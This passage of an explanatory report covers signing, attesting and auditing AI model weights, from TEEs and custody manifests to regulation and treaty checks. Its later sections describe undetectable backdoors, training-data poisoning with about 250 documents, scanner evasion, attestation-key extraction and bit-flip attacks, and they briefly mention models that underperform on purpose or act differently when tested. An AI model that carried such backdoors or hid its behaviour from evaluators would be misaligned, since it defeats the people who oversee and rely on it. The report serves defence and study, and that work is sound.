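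A matching hash identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. Imran Siddique of the company OPAQUE notes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights can still export them after a perfect attestation.

### How the weights enter the report

The processor hashes the image when it starts, but the program usually loads the weights later, from a disk that the operator controls. The program therefore has to hash the weights itself, using the copy in protected memory. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to load it, the operator could change the file between the two reads.

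Putting the digest of the weights in the report works well for a single event, such as the end of a training run, but it is slow when a model answers thousands of questions and each answer needs its own attestation. Instead, the program can create a key pair when it starts, put the public key in the report and sign each later statement with the private key. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, a hardware attestation took 23 to 32 milliseconds and an ordinary signature took less than 5. For single predictions by small models, full attestation added between 39% and 3,955% to the running time. Based on the same timings, signing with a key created at startup would have added between 17% and 117%.

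An HSM signs for anyone who can log in, while a key held in a TEE's memory signs only what the measured program gives it. The drawback is that the private key has no more protection than the rest of that memory.

Training data is harder to hash than weights. It may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from the disk as it needs them, usually in random order. Sentry uses a hash that does not depend on that order, and so do Chantasantitam and colleagues, who hash each record together with its position in the dataset, multiply the results and keep the remainder after division by a large prime.

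For example, suppose the prime is 101 and three records hash to 5, 7 and 20 in their proper positions. The product is 700, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 101, whichever record the program reads first. If the operator swaps the second and third records on the disk, the program hashes the third record with position 2 and the second with position 3, and gets, say, 11 and 63. The remainder becomes 31, so the auditor knows that something is wrong.

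Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record afterwards. Training GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record, so hashing added little. Preparing text for training took only about 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing raised the total time for that job from 236 to 379 seconds.

### What the auditor can conclude

If every check passes and the auditor recognises the image as an honest training program, he can conclude that the program ran on a genuine chip and that the two digests identify the data it read and the weights it produced. If the weights' digest also appears in the developer's signed release manifest, he can connect the training to the published model.

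An attested log is much stronger evidence than a log that the developer signs herself. In the earlier example, the training program read file 30 but recorded file 31, and the signed hash chain passed every check. An attested program that hashes what it reads would have recorded file 30. To make it record 31, the developer would have to change the program, which would change the hash of the image.

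But the auditor still has to find out what is in file 30. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* says that the system certifies only that some code ran on some data, and that users must examine both separately. A developer who put pirated novels in a file with a harmless name would still get a valid quote. The auditor also learns nothing about runs outside the TEE, or about later changes to the weights unless those are attested too.

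Hardware attestation helps most with proving the links between models. With a signature alone, anyone can name a respected model as the parent of their own. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the program that quantizes a model can hash both the original and the result, so the signer cannot invent the link. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It took 813 seconds instead of 774, and neither set of weights had to leave the protected machine. The same method can attest a benchmark score or a single answer from a model.

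*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using the TPM in the user's device to attest single answers. A program would assemble a record with the time, hashes of the question and the answer, and the hash of the model's weight manifest, and the TPM would include it in a signed quote. An auditor would check the TPM's certificate, the signature, the registers, the manifest hash and the answer. The TPM has no access to the weights, so it signs whatever manifest hash the program supplies, even if the program ran another model. The scheme therefore depends on the registers, which show whether the device started the approved software, and on that software hashing the weights it actually uses.

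### Systems built so far

AICert, a project of Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, uses a TPM to record fine-tuning. It rents a machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a fixed, public image. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the software then adds hashes of the base model, data and settings to register 14, trains the model, and adds hashes of the results to register 8. The TPM's quote covers these registers and those that recorded the machine's startup.

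Hashes cannot reveal poisoned data, and Aguirre and Millet (2024) acknowledge in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that AICert does not yet detect it. They therefore go too far when they write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. AICert works only for fine-tuning, and nobody outside the project had audited it when they wrote the article. Its documentation gives no figures for overhead.

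AICert has two further weaknesses. Its TPM is virtual software supplied by the cloud provider, so the auditor has to trust the provider. Users following the documentation also compare some inputs by their SHA-1 digests. Researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017, and a dishonest developer could exploit such a collision.

Laminator uses separate SGX enclaves to describe a dataset, train a model, measure its accuracy and make predictions. Each enclave runs a Python script, and its identity includes a hash of the script and the libraries. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, for a tiny model that trained in about a second, and 0.01% or less on the larger image and text datasets. These percentages are low partly because training on an ordinary processor is slow; one text model with two million parameters took two and a half days.

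*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel, covers several stages of a model's life. A small program runs beside each stage, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs a record with a key from the TEE. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a user can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original data. A transparency log stores the records. In early tests on small fine-tuning jobs, training took less than 8% longer.

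Atlas does not attest the GPU, so if the operator tampers with the calculations there, the record will still look correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues also point out that Atlas hashes whole files, so the operator could change a dataset after the hashing while the program is still reading records from it. Their system addresses both problems.

| System | What signs | Largest model in the tests | Extra time | GPU attested |
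|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | Virtual TPM | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Laminator | Intel SGX | 14.7 million parameters | Up to 0.32% for training | No GPU used |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | About 2 billion parameters | Under 8% for training | No |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX with one H100 | 8 billion parameters | Up to 2.3% for fine-tuning, 5.6% for training | Yes |

The overhead figures for Laminator and from Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude the overhead of running in a TEE, because the comparison runs also used a TEE. Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests with Llama 2 in which Intel's TEEs added less than 10% overhead.

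None of these systems has attested a large training run on many GPUs. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example has 2 TB of weights, which would fill at least 22 GPUs of the kind Chantasantitam and colleagues used, before counting the optimizer's state. Real runs use thousands of GPUs. Each GPU and each connection between machines would need its own evidence, because one corrupted machine can affect the weights on all the others. Chantasantitam and colleagues say their dataset hashes would combine easily across machines, but they leave corrupted machines and the complexity of verification to future work. Spoczynski and colleagues also list distributed training as future work.

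*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, published in October 2025 by two of the designers of Atlas, describes a framework that hashes the weights on the GPUs that will run them, as Sentry does. Each GPU hashes its own share, and the results form one Merkle tree. Hashing on the GPUs shortens the time between checking the weights and using them, during which an attacker with access to GPU memory could change them.

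The design covers many GPUs but still lacks hardware attestation, which depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a TEE's protection to attached devices. The designers expected TDX Connect in future hardware. Until then, the GPU produces a fast but unattested hash. The designers say that the time to check a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but they publish no detailed measurements. The claim is plausible because the 32 GB per second connection they quote would deliver the model to a GPU in about three seconds. Their other claim, less than a millisecond per gigabyte, can hold only for weights already in GPU memory, because a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds to arrive over that connection.

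### Releasing a key only to an attested program

An outsider can check the attestation to learn about a model, and a key store can check it before releasing a key. The key store's check is useful to a developer who wants to let a customer run a model on the customer's own machines but not copy it.

OPAQUE published a format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a manifest that identifies them and lists the software allowed to decrypt them. A custodian, who runs the key store, signs it too. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

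1. The program on the customer's machine asks the key store for a challenge, which works only once.
2. The program creates a temporary key pair. The processor signs a report that includes the challenge, the program's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
3. The key store checks the certificates, the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and the challenge. It also checks that the measurement is on the developer's list.
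4. If everything matches, the key store encrypts the decryption key under the temporary public key and sends it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

The temporary key makes it useless for a customer to forward someone else's valid report, because he would receive an encrypted key that only the other machine could open. The program must renew its permission at set intervals or stop and erase the key. An optional field links the manifest to an OMS signature, so the customer can also check who published the weights.

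The public demonstration does not test the exchange on secure hardware. It runs the key store and the customer's program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique ran it once with an approved measurement and once with a changed one, and it released the key only the first time. The test suite has 91 cases in four levels, of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They test the rules of the format against made-up certificates, and none verifies the cryptographic evidence from a GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers at two cloud providers. A developer who wants to rely on the format should test the exchange on the machines she plans to use.

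The decryption key has to leave the key store, unlike a signing key in an HSM. A developer could keep her signing key non-exportable and still require attestation before signing. Her signing service would send a manifest's digest to the HSM only after checking an attestation that an approved program, running in a TEE, had hashed the files. The service would have to do this check because PKCS #11 has no standard command for it. The check would prevent an intruder on the server from submitting a digest of his choice, as Adobe's intruders in effect did. He could still swap the files before the approved program read them, unless the attestation also covered the training that produced them.

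### Physical attacks

All these systems depend on nobody being able to extract the chip's attestation key or interfere with protected memory. In autumn 2025, three groups of university researchers each showed that someone with physical access to the machine could do so cheaply by attaching a device to the connection between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Reported equipment cost | Finding |
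|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Defeated the protections of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with newer DDR5 memory and forged TDX quotes that passed verification |

TEE.fail also used its forged attestation quotes to make AI work appear to be running under NVIDIA's GPU protection when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the hardware.

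That reply is reasonable for the customers these products were mainly built for. A hospital that rents a cloud server worries about other tenants, hackers and perhaps a curious administrator. The cloud provider guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff tampered with machines. An attacker would have to get past the guards and then attach equipment to the right server without anyone noticing.

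A developer who attests her own training run on her own machines faces none of these obstacles. She owns the building, she can take as long as she likes, and the equipment costs a tiny fraction of a large training run. If she extracts one attestation key, she can write a false report about any training run and sign it as that processor. The auditor would find a valid signature, a correct certificate chain and his own nonce. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the key.

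An auditor can limit the damage from an extracted key by keeping a list of the developer's processors. A run on a thousand servers should come with evidence from all of them, so an attacker would need many keys instead of one. But the attacker can reuse the same equipment, so extracting each further key mainly takes time.

The Weight Custody Manifest has the same difficulty, since it is supposed to restrain the customer who owns the machine. A customer who extracts the decryption key once can keep a copy of the weights, and refusing to renew the customer's permission will not get them back. OPAQUE refers users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

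The academic designs do not defend against physical attacks either. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude them, and Chantasantitam and colleagues, writing a few months after TEE.fail, specifically exclude devices attached to the memory connection. Chantasantitam's group also checked its protocol with software for finding logical flaws and found that a dishonest operator could not forge a report. That result assumes the chip's keys stay secret, so it does not cover TEE.fail. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a leaked attestation key would undermine their claims, and leave prevention to the manufacturer.

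HSM makers have taken this threat more seriously, and their Level 4 devices use sensors and key erasure to counter it. Ordinary AI servers have no such protection, and their memory sits in sockets a technician can reach in minutes. Chips designed for inspection from the start might close this gap.

For now, a simpler answer is to keep the machines away from the developer being audited. Vandendriessche and colleagues built their neutral training platform without a TEE, partly because SGX and TDX have a history of leaking secrets, but designed it so that one could be added later. The two protections complement each other, since an independent operator with locked rooms makes physical attacks harder for the developer, and a TEE makes it harder for the operator's staff to alter the training or copy the weights. A developer who insists on using her own building could accept seals, cameras and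 unannounced inspections instead, but the auditor would then have to trust the inspectors as well as the chip.

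## What a signature cannot say about a model's behaviour

Suppose that a developer keeps her signing key in a Level 4 HSM, that a TEE has attested her training run, and that the files on a customer's disk match her signed manifest. The customer still doesn't know whether the model will do something harmful next week. The argument has four steps:

1. The signature covers a digest.
2. The digest fixes the bytes of the model's files.
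3. The bytes determine behaviour only together with the code, prompt, tools and hardware that run them.
4. Nobody can reliably read behaviour off the bytes.

The first two steps follow from the properties of signatures and hashes, but the other two need evidence. If all four hold, a developer can sign a model with a hidden flaw, knowingly or not, and the signature will still verify.

### The same weights in different settings

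Most companies give a model a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), and many connect it to tools such as a web browser, but the weight file contains neither. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a model with modest ability of its own can become a powerful agent once other software gives it tools and a lasting memory.

Extra computation has a similar effect. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, and the user's program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 attempts the chance of success is

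1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A model's weights and signature are the same whether it makes one attempt at a task or a hundred, but its capability may differ. Ansari writes that repeated attempts and longer reasoning may let a model trained with 10^24 operations match a capability that would otherwise take 10^26.

A developer can add a prompt and code to the manifest, but most customers replace them with their own. A claim about the model's behaviour therefore has to specify the prompt and code as well as the weights.

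### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it can then sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

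Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about this situation. One applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. In effect, the firm's model checks the small details of each application for a valid signature, and the firm keeps the private key. The mathematics that protects a developer's signature on a model can therefore also protect a backdoor inside it. The bank cannot feasibly find even one application that the backdoored model treats differently than a model without the backdoor would, just as it cannot forge a signature. Even if it obtains some doctored applications, it cannot make a new one.

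This proof assumes that the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspected the network itself might notice the extra components.

In the other result, a bank has the complete weights and the training data but still cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This result holds only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, in which training adjusts just the last step of the calculation, and networks with a single hidden layer. The proof for the first kind assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the second assumes that nobody can efficiently find certain faint patterns hidden in random data (the planted clique and sparse PCA problems). The result does not cover the many-layered networks behind language models, so it does not rule out a reliable scanner for those.

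The second result is also a problem for training records. The cheating firm runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Every entry in its record could be accurate, and even publishing the random numbers would not expose the backdoor, because they look random, so somebody else has to choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them or that several servers generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' rule of computing the seed from the training data, described earlier, should also leave a developer little room to tamper with them.

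The bank could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each application works if the bank knows roughly how large the changes that trigger the backdoor are, but a firm that knows about the noise can plan for it. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

### Poisoned training data

A developer can also unknowingly sign a backdoored model, because outsiders can plant backdoors through the training data. Large models are trained on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

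Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs by training 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), or 0.00016%.

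Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a model switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

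The paper describes these behaviours as a narrow subset of possible backdoors. More complex ones may need more poisoned documents. The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments are good evidence that a large dataset does not dilute poison, but weaker evidence that an attacker could control a finished commercial model.

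An accurate training record would list all 250 documents, and a TEE would correctly attest that the program had read them. But neither the record nor the attestation would give anyone a reason to look at those documents among millions of others.

### What scanners could find in 2026

A Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing them in advance detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The backdoors in that test always produced a fixed output. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested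 had 14 billion parameters.

Microsoft's scanner relies on a backdoored model revealing traces of its trigger when it writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely written texts had anything to do with it. The test covered only one backdoor, but it suggests that some backdoors leave few such traces.

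The fourth step of the argument includes the word "reliably" because of work like Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). Khilar's method examines only the weights, without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the scan. Khilar reports the attack's own success rate for eight of those cases, and in each the backdoor still worked every time. In the other eight, the weights still contained signs of the trigger, which the method found but did not rank highest overall. A better scanner might therefore recover some of those triggers, though the attacker would presumably then adapt again.

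Other tools check inputs as they arrive. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens requests to models with adapters, and it rejected 98.5% of the inputs that contained a trigger and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean requests a day would reject about 34,000 of them. The filter protects a running service but does not establish that the weights are clean.

A company should still scan a model before using it, because a scan takes few resources and catches tampering by careless attackers. A clean result does not rule out more careful tampering in a large model.

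### After the signature check

A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so he cannot hash them. The provider can advertise a signed model and answer his questions with a cheaper one, such as a heavily quantized copy. Comparing answers gives him only weak evidence, because the same model often answers the same question differently. Ansari lists providers lying about which model they run as one of the threats that rules for deployed AI must handle. Ansari examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use and found none adequate against a provider with a state's resources.

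An honest provider can load the right weights and still have them altered in memory. Researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by changing a single bit in a GPU's memory (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). They did not need direct access to that part of the memory. Their attack causes electrical interference between memory regions, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

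One bit can matter this much because computers store a weight as a fraction and an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, the exponent bits of 0.5 are 01110. Changing the first bit to 1 in memory turns the weight into 32,768, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The file on disk is unchanged, so it still matches its signature.

In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on the machine that runs a model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) says the attack could affect the model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that chatbots on compromised machines can give faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium's report, quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business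 Times, 2026), calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the model that someone verified and the one in memory that produces the answers. Prompts and adapters in memory are exposed in the same way as weights.

*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change to a model that writes software, one of the company's examples, could make it choose unsafe components or weaken the way programs check certificates. The demonstration does not show how often such attacks happen, since the attacker first needs deep control of the machine and Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of attack. But the weakness is real, because a check of the model's file cannot detect a later change in memory.

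Hashing the weights again while the model runs, as Sentry can do on a GPU, would detect changes to the weights but not to the prompt. An attacker who controls the machine might also falsify the check. A TEE defends better against malicious software on the host, although the physical attacks described earlier still apply.

### Signing a test report

Signatures can still make evidence about behaviour more useful. An evaluator who tests a model can sign a report that names the model's digest. Tan and colleagues point out that nobody can then transfer the claim to another artifact. Without the digest, a developer could have a cautious version tested and release a different one under the same name.

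The evaluator should sign with their own key, kept in their own HSM, so that the developer cannot improve a bad score. CoSAI's scheme allows for such separate claims. To be useful, the report needs more than a score:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Digest of the model's manifest | Ties the result to one set of files |
| System prompt, tools and code | The result may not hold in another setting |
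| Attempts allowed per task | Extra attempts can raise the score sharply |
| Digests of the questions and the grading program | Show whether two models took the same test |
| Score and number of questions | Show how precise the result is |
| Evaluator and date | Show who is responsible, and which tests came later |

A dishonest or careless evaluator can sign a score for a test that never took place. A real test can also be hard to run, because the developer may not want to hand over the weights, and the evaluator may not want to hand over questions that the developer could train the model on.

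Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems by running the test in a TEE:

1. The developer and the auditor check the TEE's attestation. She sends it the encrypted weights, and he sends the encrypted questions and test program.
2. The TEE runs the test and produces a signed statement with the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The statement goes into a public transparency log.
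3. When users later talk to the model, a TEE loads the weights, compares their hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a statement that ties it to the question, the model and the score.

The third step deals with the provider substituting a different model for the audited one. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car accident, after which the operator could prove in court that the car was running the model that had passed the audit.

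They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

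Schnabl and colleagues say their system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure corresponds to the ordinary processor without a TEE. At their prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expect a version with a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. The later H100 work described above suggests it could be even smaller.

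To fit the model into the TEE, Schnabl and colleagues had to quantize it to four bits per weight, and it scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full version on the GPU. Their protocol lets a developer have the quantized version audited and then serve the full one, on the grounds that the first approximates the second. This is risky for safety tests, given the quantization attack described earlier, so the audit should cover the version that users get.

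Users also cannot read the secret questions, so they have to take the word of the auditor, or of a regulator who has seen the test, that the questions were worth asking.

### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. To use one with a model, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The provider can then send an answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the customer's question. The customer does not have to trust a chip maker, and nobody can defeat the proof by attaching a device to the memory.

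Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and computes

X·r = (17, 23), so W·(X·r) = (63, 143)

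Y·r = (63, 143)

The results match. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, Y·r would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes a trillion.

In this example the customer sees the weights. A zero-knowledge proof allows similar checks on hidden values, but the provider has to do much more computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system for such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than running the model in a TEE. Their TEE would need about 15 hours for 100,000 tokens, so a method only 100 times slower would need about two months. Newer systems may be faster, but zero-knowledge proofs are still a poor way to prove every answer from a large model.

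Spot checks would take less computation than proving every answer. If a provider must be able to prove any answer on demand and uses another model for a tenth of its answers, 44 random checks give a 99% chance of catching it, by the same formula as for training records. The developer would also have to sign the proof's commitment to the weights, because this commitment usually differs from the SHA-256 digest in the manifest.

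### What tests miss

A proof or an attestation can show that a model got a certain score. How well the score predicts later behaviour depends on the test. If a model answers 1,000 random questions without a harmful response, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar questions is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day could still fail 3,000 times.

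Random questions are almost useless for finding backdoors. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 125 trillion possible sequences, so no benchmark will contain it by chance.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions laboratories. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but a model may still recognise them as a test. The TEE would then sign a genuine but misleading score.

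Monitoring a model's internal activity during use may help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on models that researchers had deliberately trained to turn harmful when given a signal. When simple detectors scored one case where the model was about to turn harmful and one harmless case, they gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. Nobody knows whether the detectors would work as well on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident. Tan and colleagues also recommend limiting the damage by giving a model only the network access, files and permissions its job requires.

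### The objection that signing creates false confidence

A signature proves little about a model's behaviour, so it may do harm by making people feel safe. A manager who sees that a model is "signed and verified" may skip the tests. The worry is reasonable, since a valid signature helped the SolarWinds backdoor escape attention. A signature can help a developer show that a tampered copy is not hers, but if the fault was in the files she signed, it is evidence against her. Some advocates promise too much, such as CoSAI, which writes that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when something fails.

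Verification software could prevent some of the confusion by reporting that the files have not changed since a named developer signed them, instead of calling the model "verified".

The main reply to the objection is that unsigned models have the same hidden flaws and give users less information when someone finds one. The signature identifies who released the faulty files, and a signed test report identifies who vouched for them. Developers and evaluators have a reason to be careful because they could lose users' trust.

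Digests also make a recall possible, much as batch numbers do for medicines. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular model and trace it to 250 poisoned documents. The developer publishes the digest of the faulty release, and each company searches its servers for that digest. Companies can then follow the signed links from parent to child models to find the fine-tuned and quantized versions. Other developers search their training records for the same documents to find out which of their models may have the same backdoor.

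The recall will miss copies that someone modified without signing a link to the original, and documents that differ by a single space. Developers also cannot delete weights from other people's computers. But a company that recorded the digest of every model it installed could find the faulty ones in minutes. If it had recorded only their names, it would have to hash every model again or guess.

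## Uses in regulation and in agreements between states

A developer who finds a fault in a released model can ask users to search for the model's digest. A government can order a recall or require developers to keep records, report accidents and stay below a limit on training. Signed digests would help with all of these, but current laws hardly mention them.

### What the law asks for

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, large developers must file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights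 from unauthorised modification or transfer. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writes that developers must safeguard their weights from 1 January 2027, a year earlier than the text of the Act requires.

The Illinois Act requires an outside auditor to check compliance every year and the lead auditor to sign the report. It requires no other signature and does not mention digests or signing weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements as substantially the same as those of California and New York, so those states probably don't require signing weights either.

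The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists the resulting duties, which include reporting serious incidents and ensuring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model. A voluntary code of practice explains what adequate means. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who adopt the code keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights. They encrypt the weights, keep the encryption keys in a TPM, and use attested TEEs "as appropriate". These measures mainly protect the weights from theft. The chapter's list of security measures does not include signing the weights.

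The transparency part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form with a field for "model authenticity", and gives a secure hash as an example of what to enter, "where available". Only regulators can see this field, and only on request. Companies that build on the model do not receive it, although they need to check what they downloaded. The transparency rules also exempt most free and open-source models, whose weights anyone can copy and repost.

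Developers must keep this documentation for ten years and protect it from "unintended alterations". An ordinary backup might satisfy that rule, but a signed hash chain would also expose deliberate changes.

At the federal level, a US executive order required developers to report large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Federal advice, which private developers are free to ignore, has been more specific about signing than any of these laws. In April 2024, the NSA and partner agencies recommended in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* that organisations use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where model files come from. They also suggested storing the hashes of each release in a secure vault or an HSM.

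### What a regulator could do with a digest

A regulator that approves models could sign a statement listing the model's digest, the tests it passed and the settings in which the approval applies. A hospital could then configure its server to load only models that have such a statement.

Every change to a model produces a new digest. Illinois requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but a digest doesn't show whether a change was substantial. The regulator would have to approve every version, or let the developer sign a link from the old version to the new one and check a sample of those links itself.

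Digests have a simpler use in incident reports. In Illinois a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident, with its date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The Act does not require the report to identify the version of the model involved. The EU code requires reports to name the model, but under the code's definition one model can have many versions. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice on Monday, the provider updates it on Tuesday, and investigators begin testing on Friday. They may test the new version and find nothing wrong. With a digest in the report, they would know which weights to request, if the developer has kept them. The retention periods in the Act and the code apply to documents, so a regulator would also need a rule requiring developers to keep weights.

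*Article 93* of the EU AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Listing digests in the request would make clear which release it covers. But the request goes to the provider, so, like a developer's own recall, it would not reach every downloaded or modified copy.

A regulator could also use existing technology to check whether a developer has altered its training records. Each week, the developer would send the regulator the signed head of the records' hash chain, which reveals nothing about the training data or weights. In a later dispute, the regulator could check the full records against those heads.

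Penalties would make it riskier to falsify the record when it is first made. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own framework, and fines large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover since 2 August 2026. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, while the Illinois maximum is small enough to treat as a routine business expense. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This delay does not affect the Commission's power to fine providers.

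### Checking an agreement between states

A regulator can fine or audit developers in its own country, but a state that wants to check a rival's promises can do neither to the rival's developers, and the rival government may be helping them cheat.

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. Existing limits of this kind rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would log digests, at random moments, of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would compare the logs with the developer's training records.

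Inspectors also have to rule out training that nobody declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the remaining hours could not hide a forbidden run. For example, suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. The forbidden run would take

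10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

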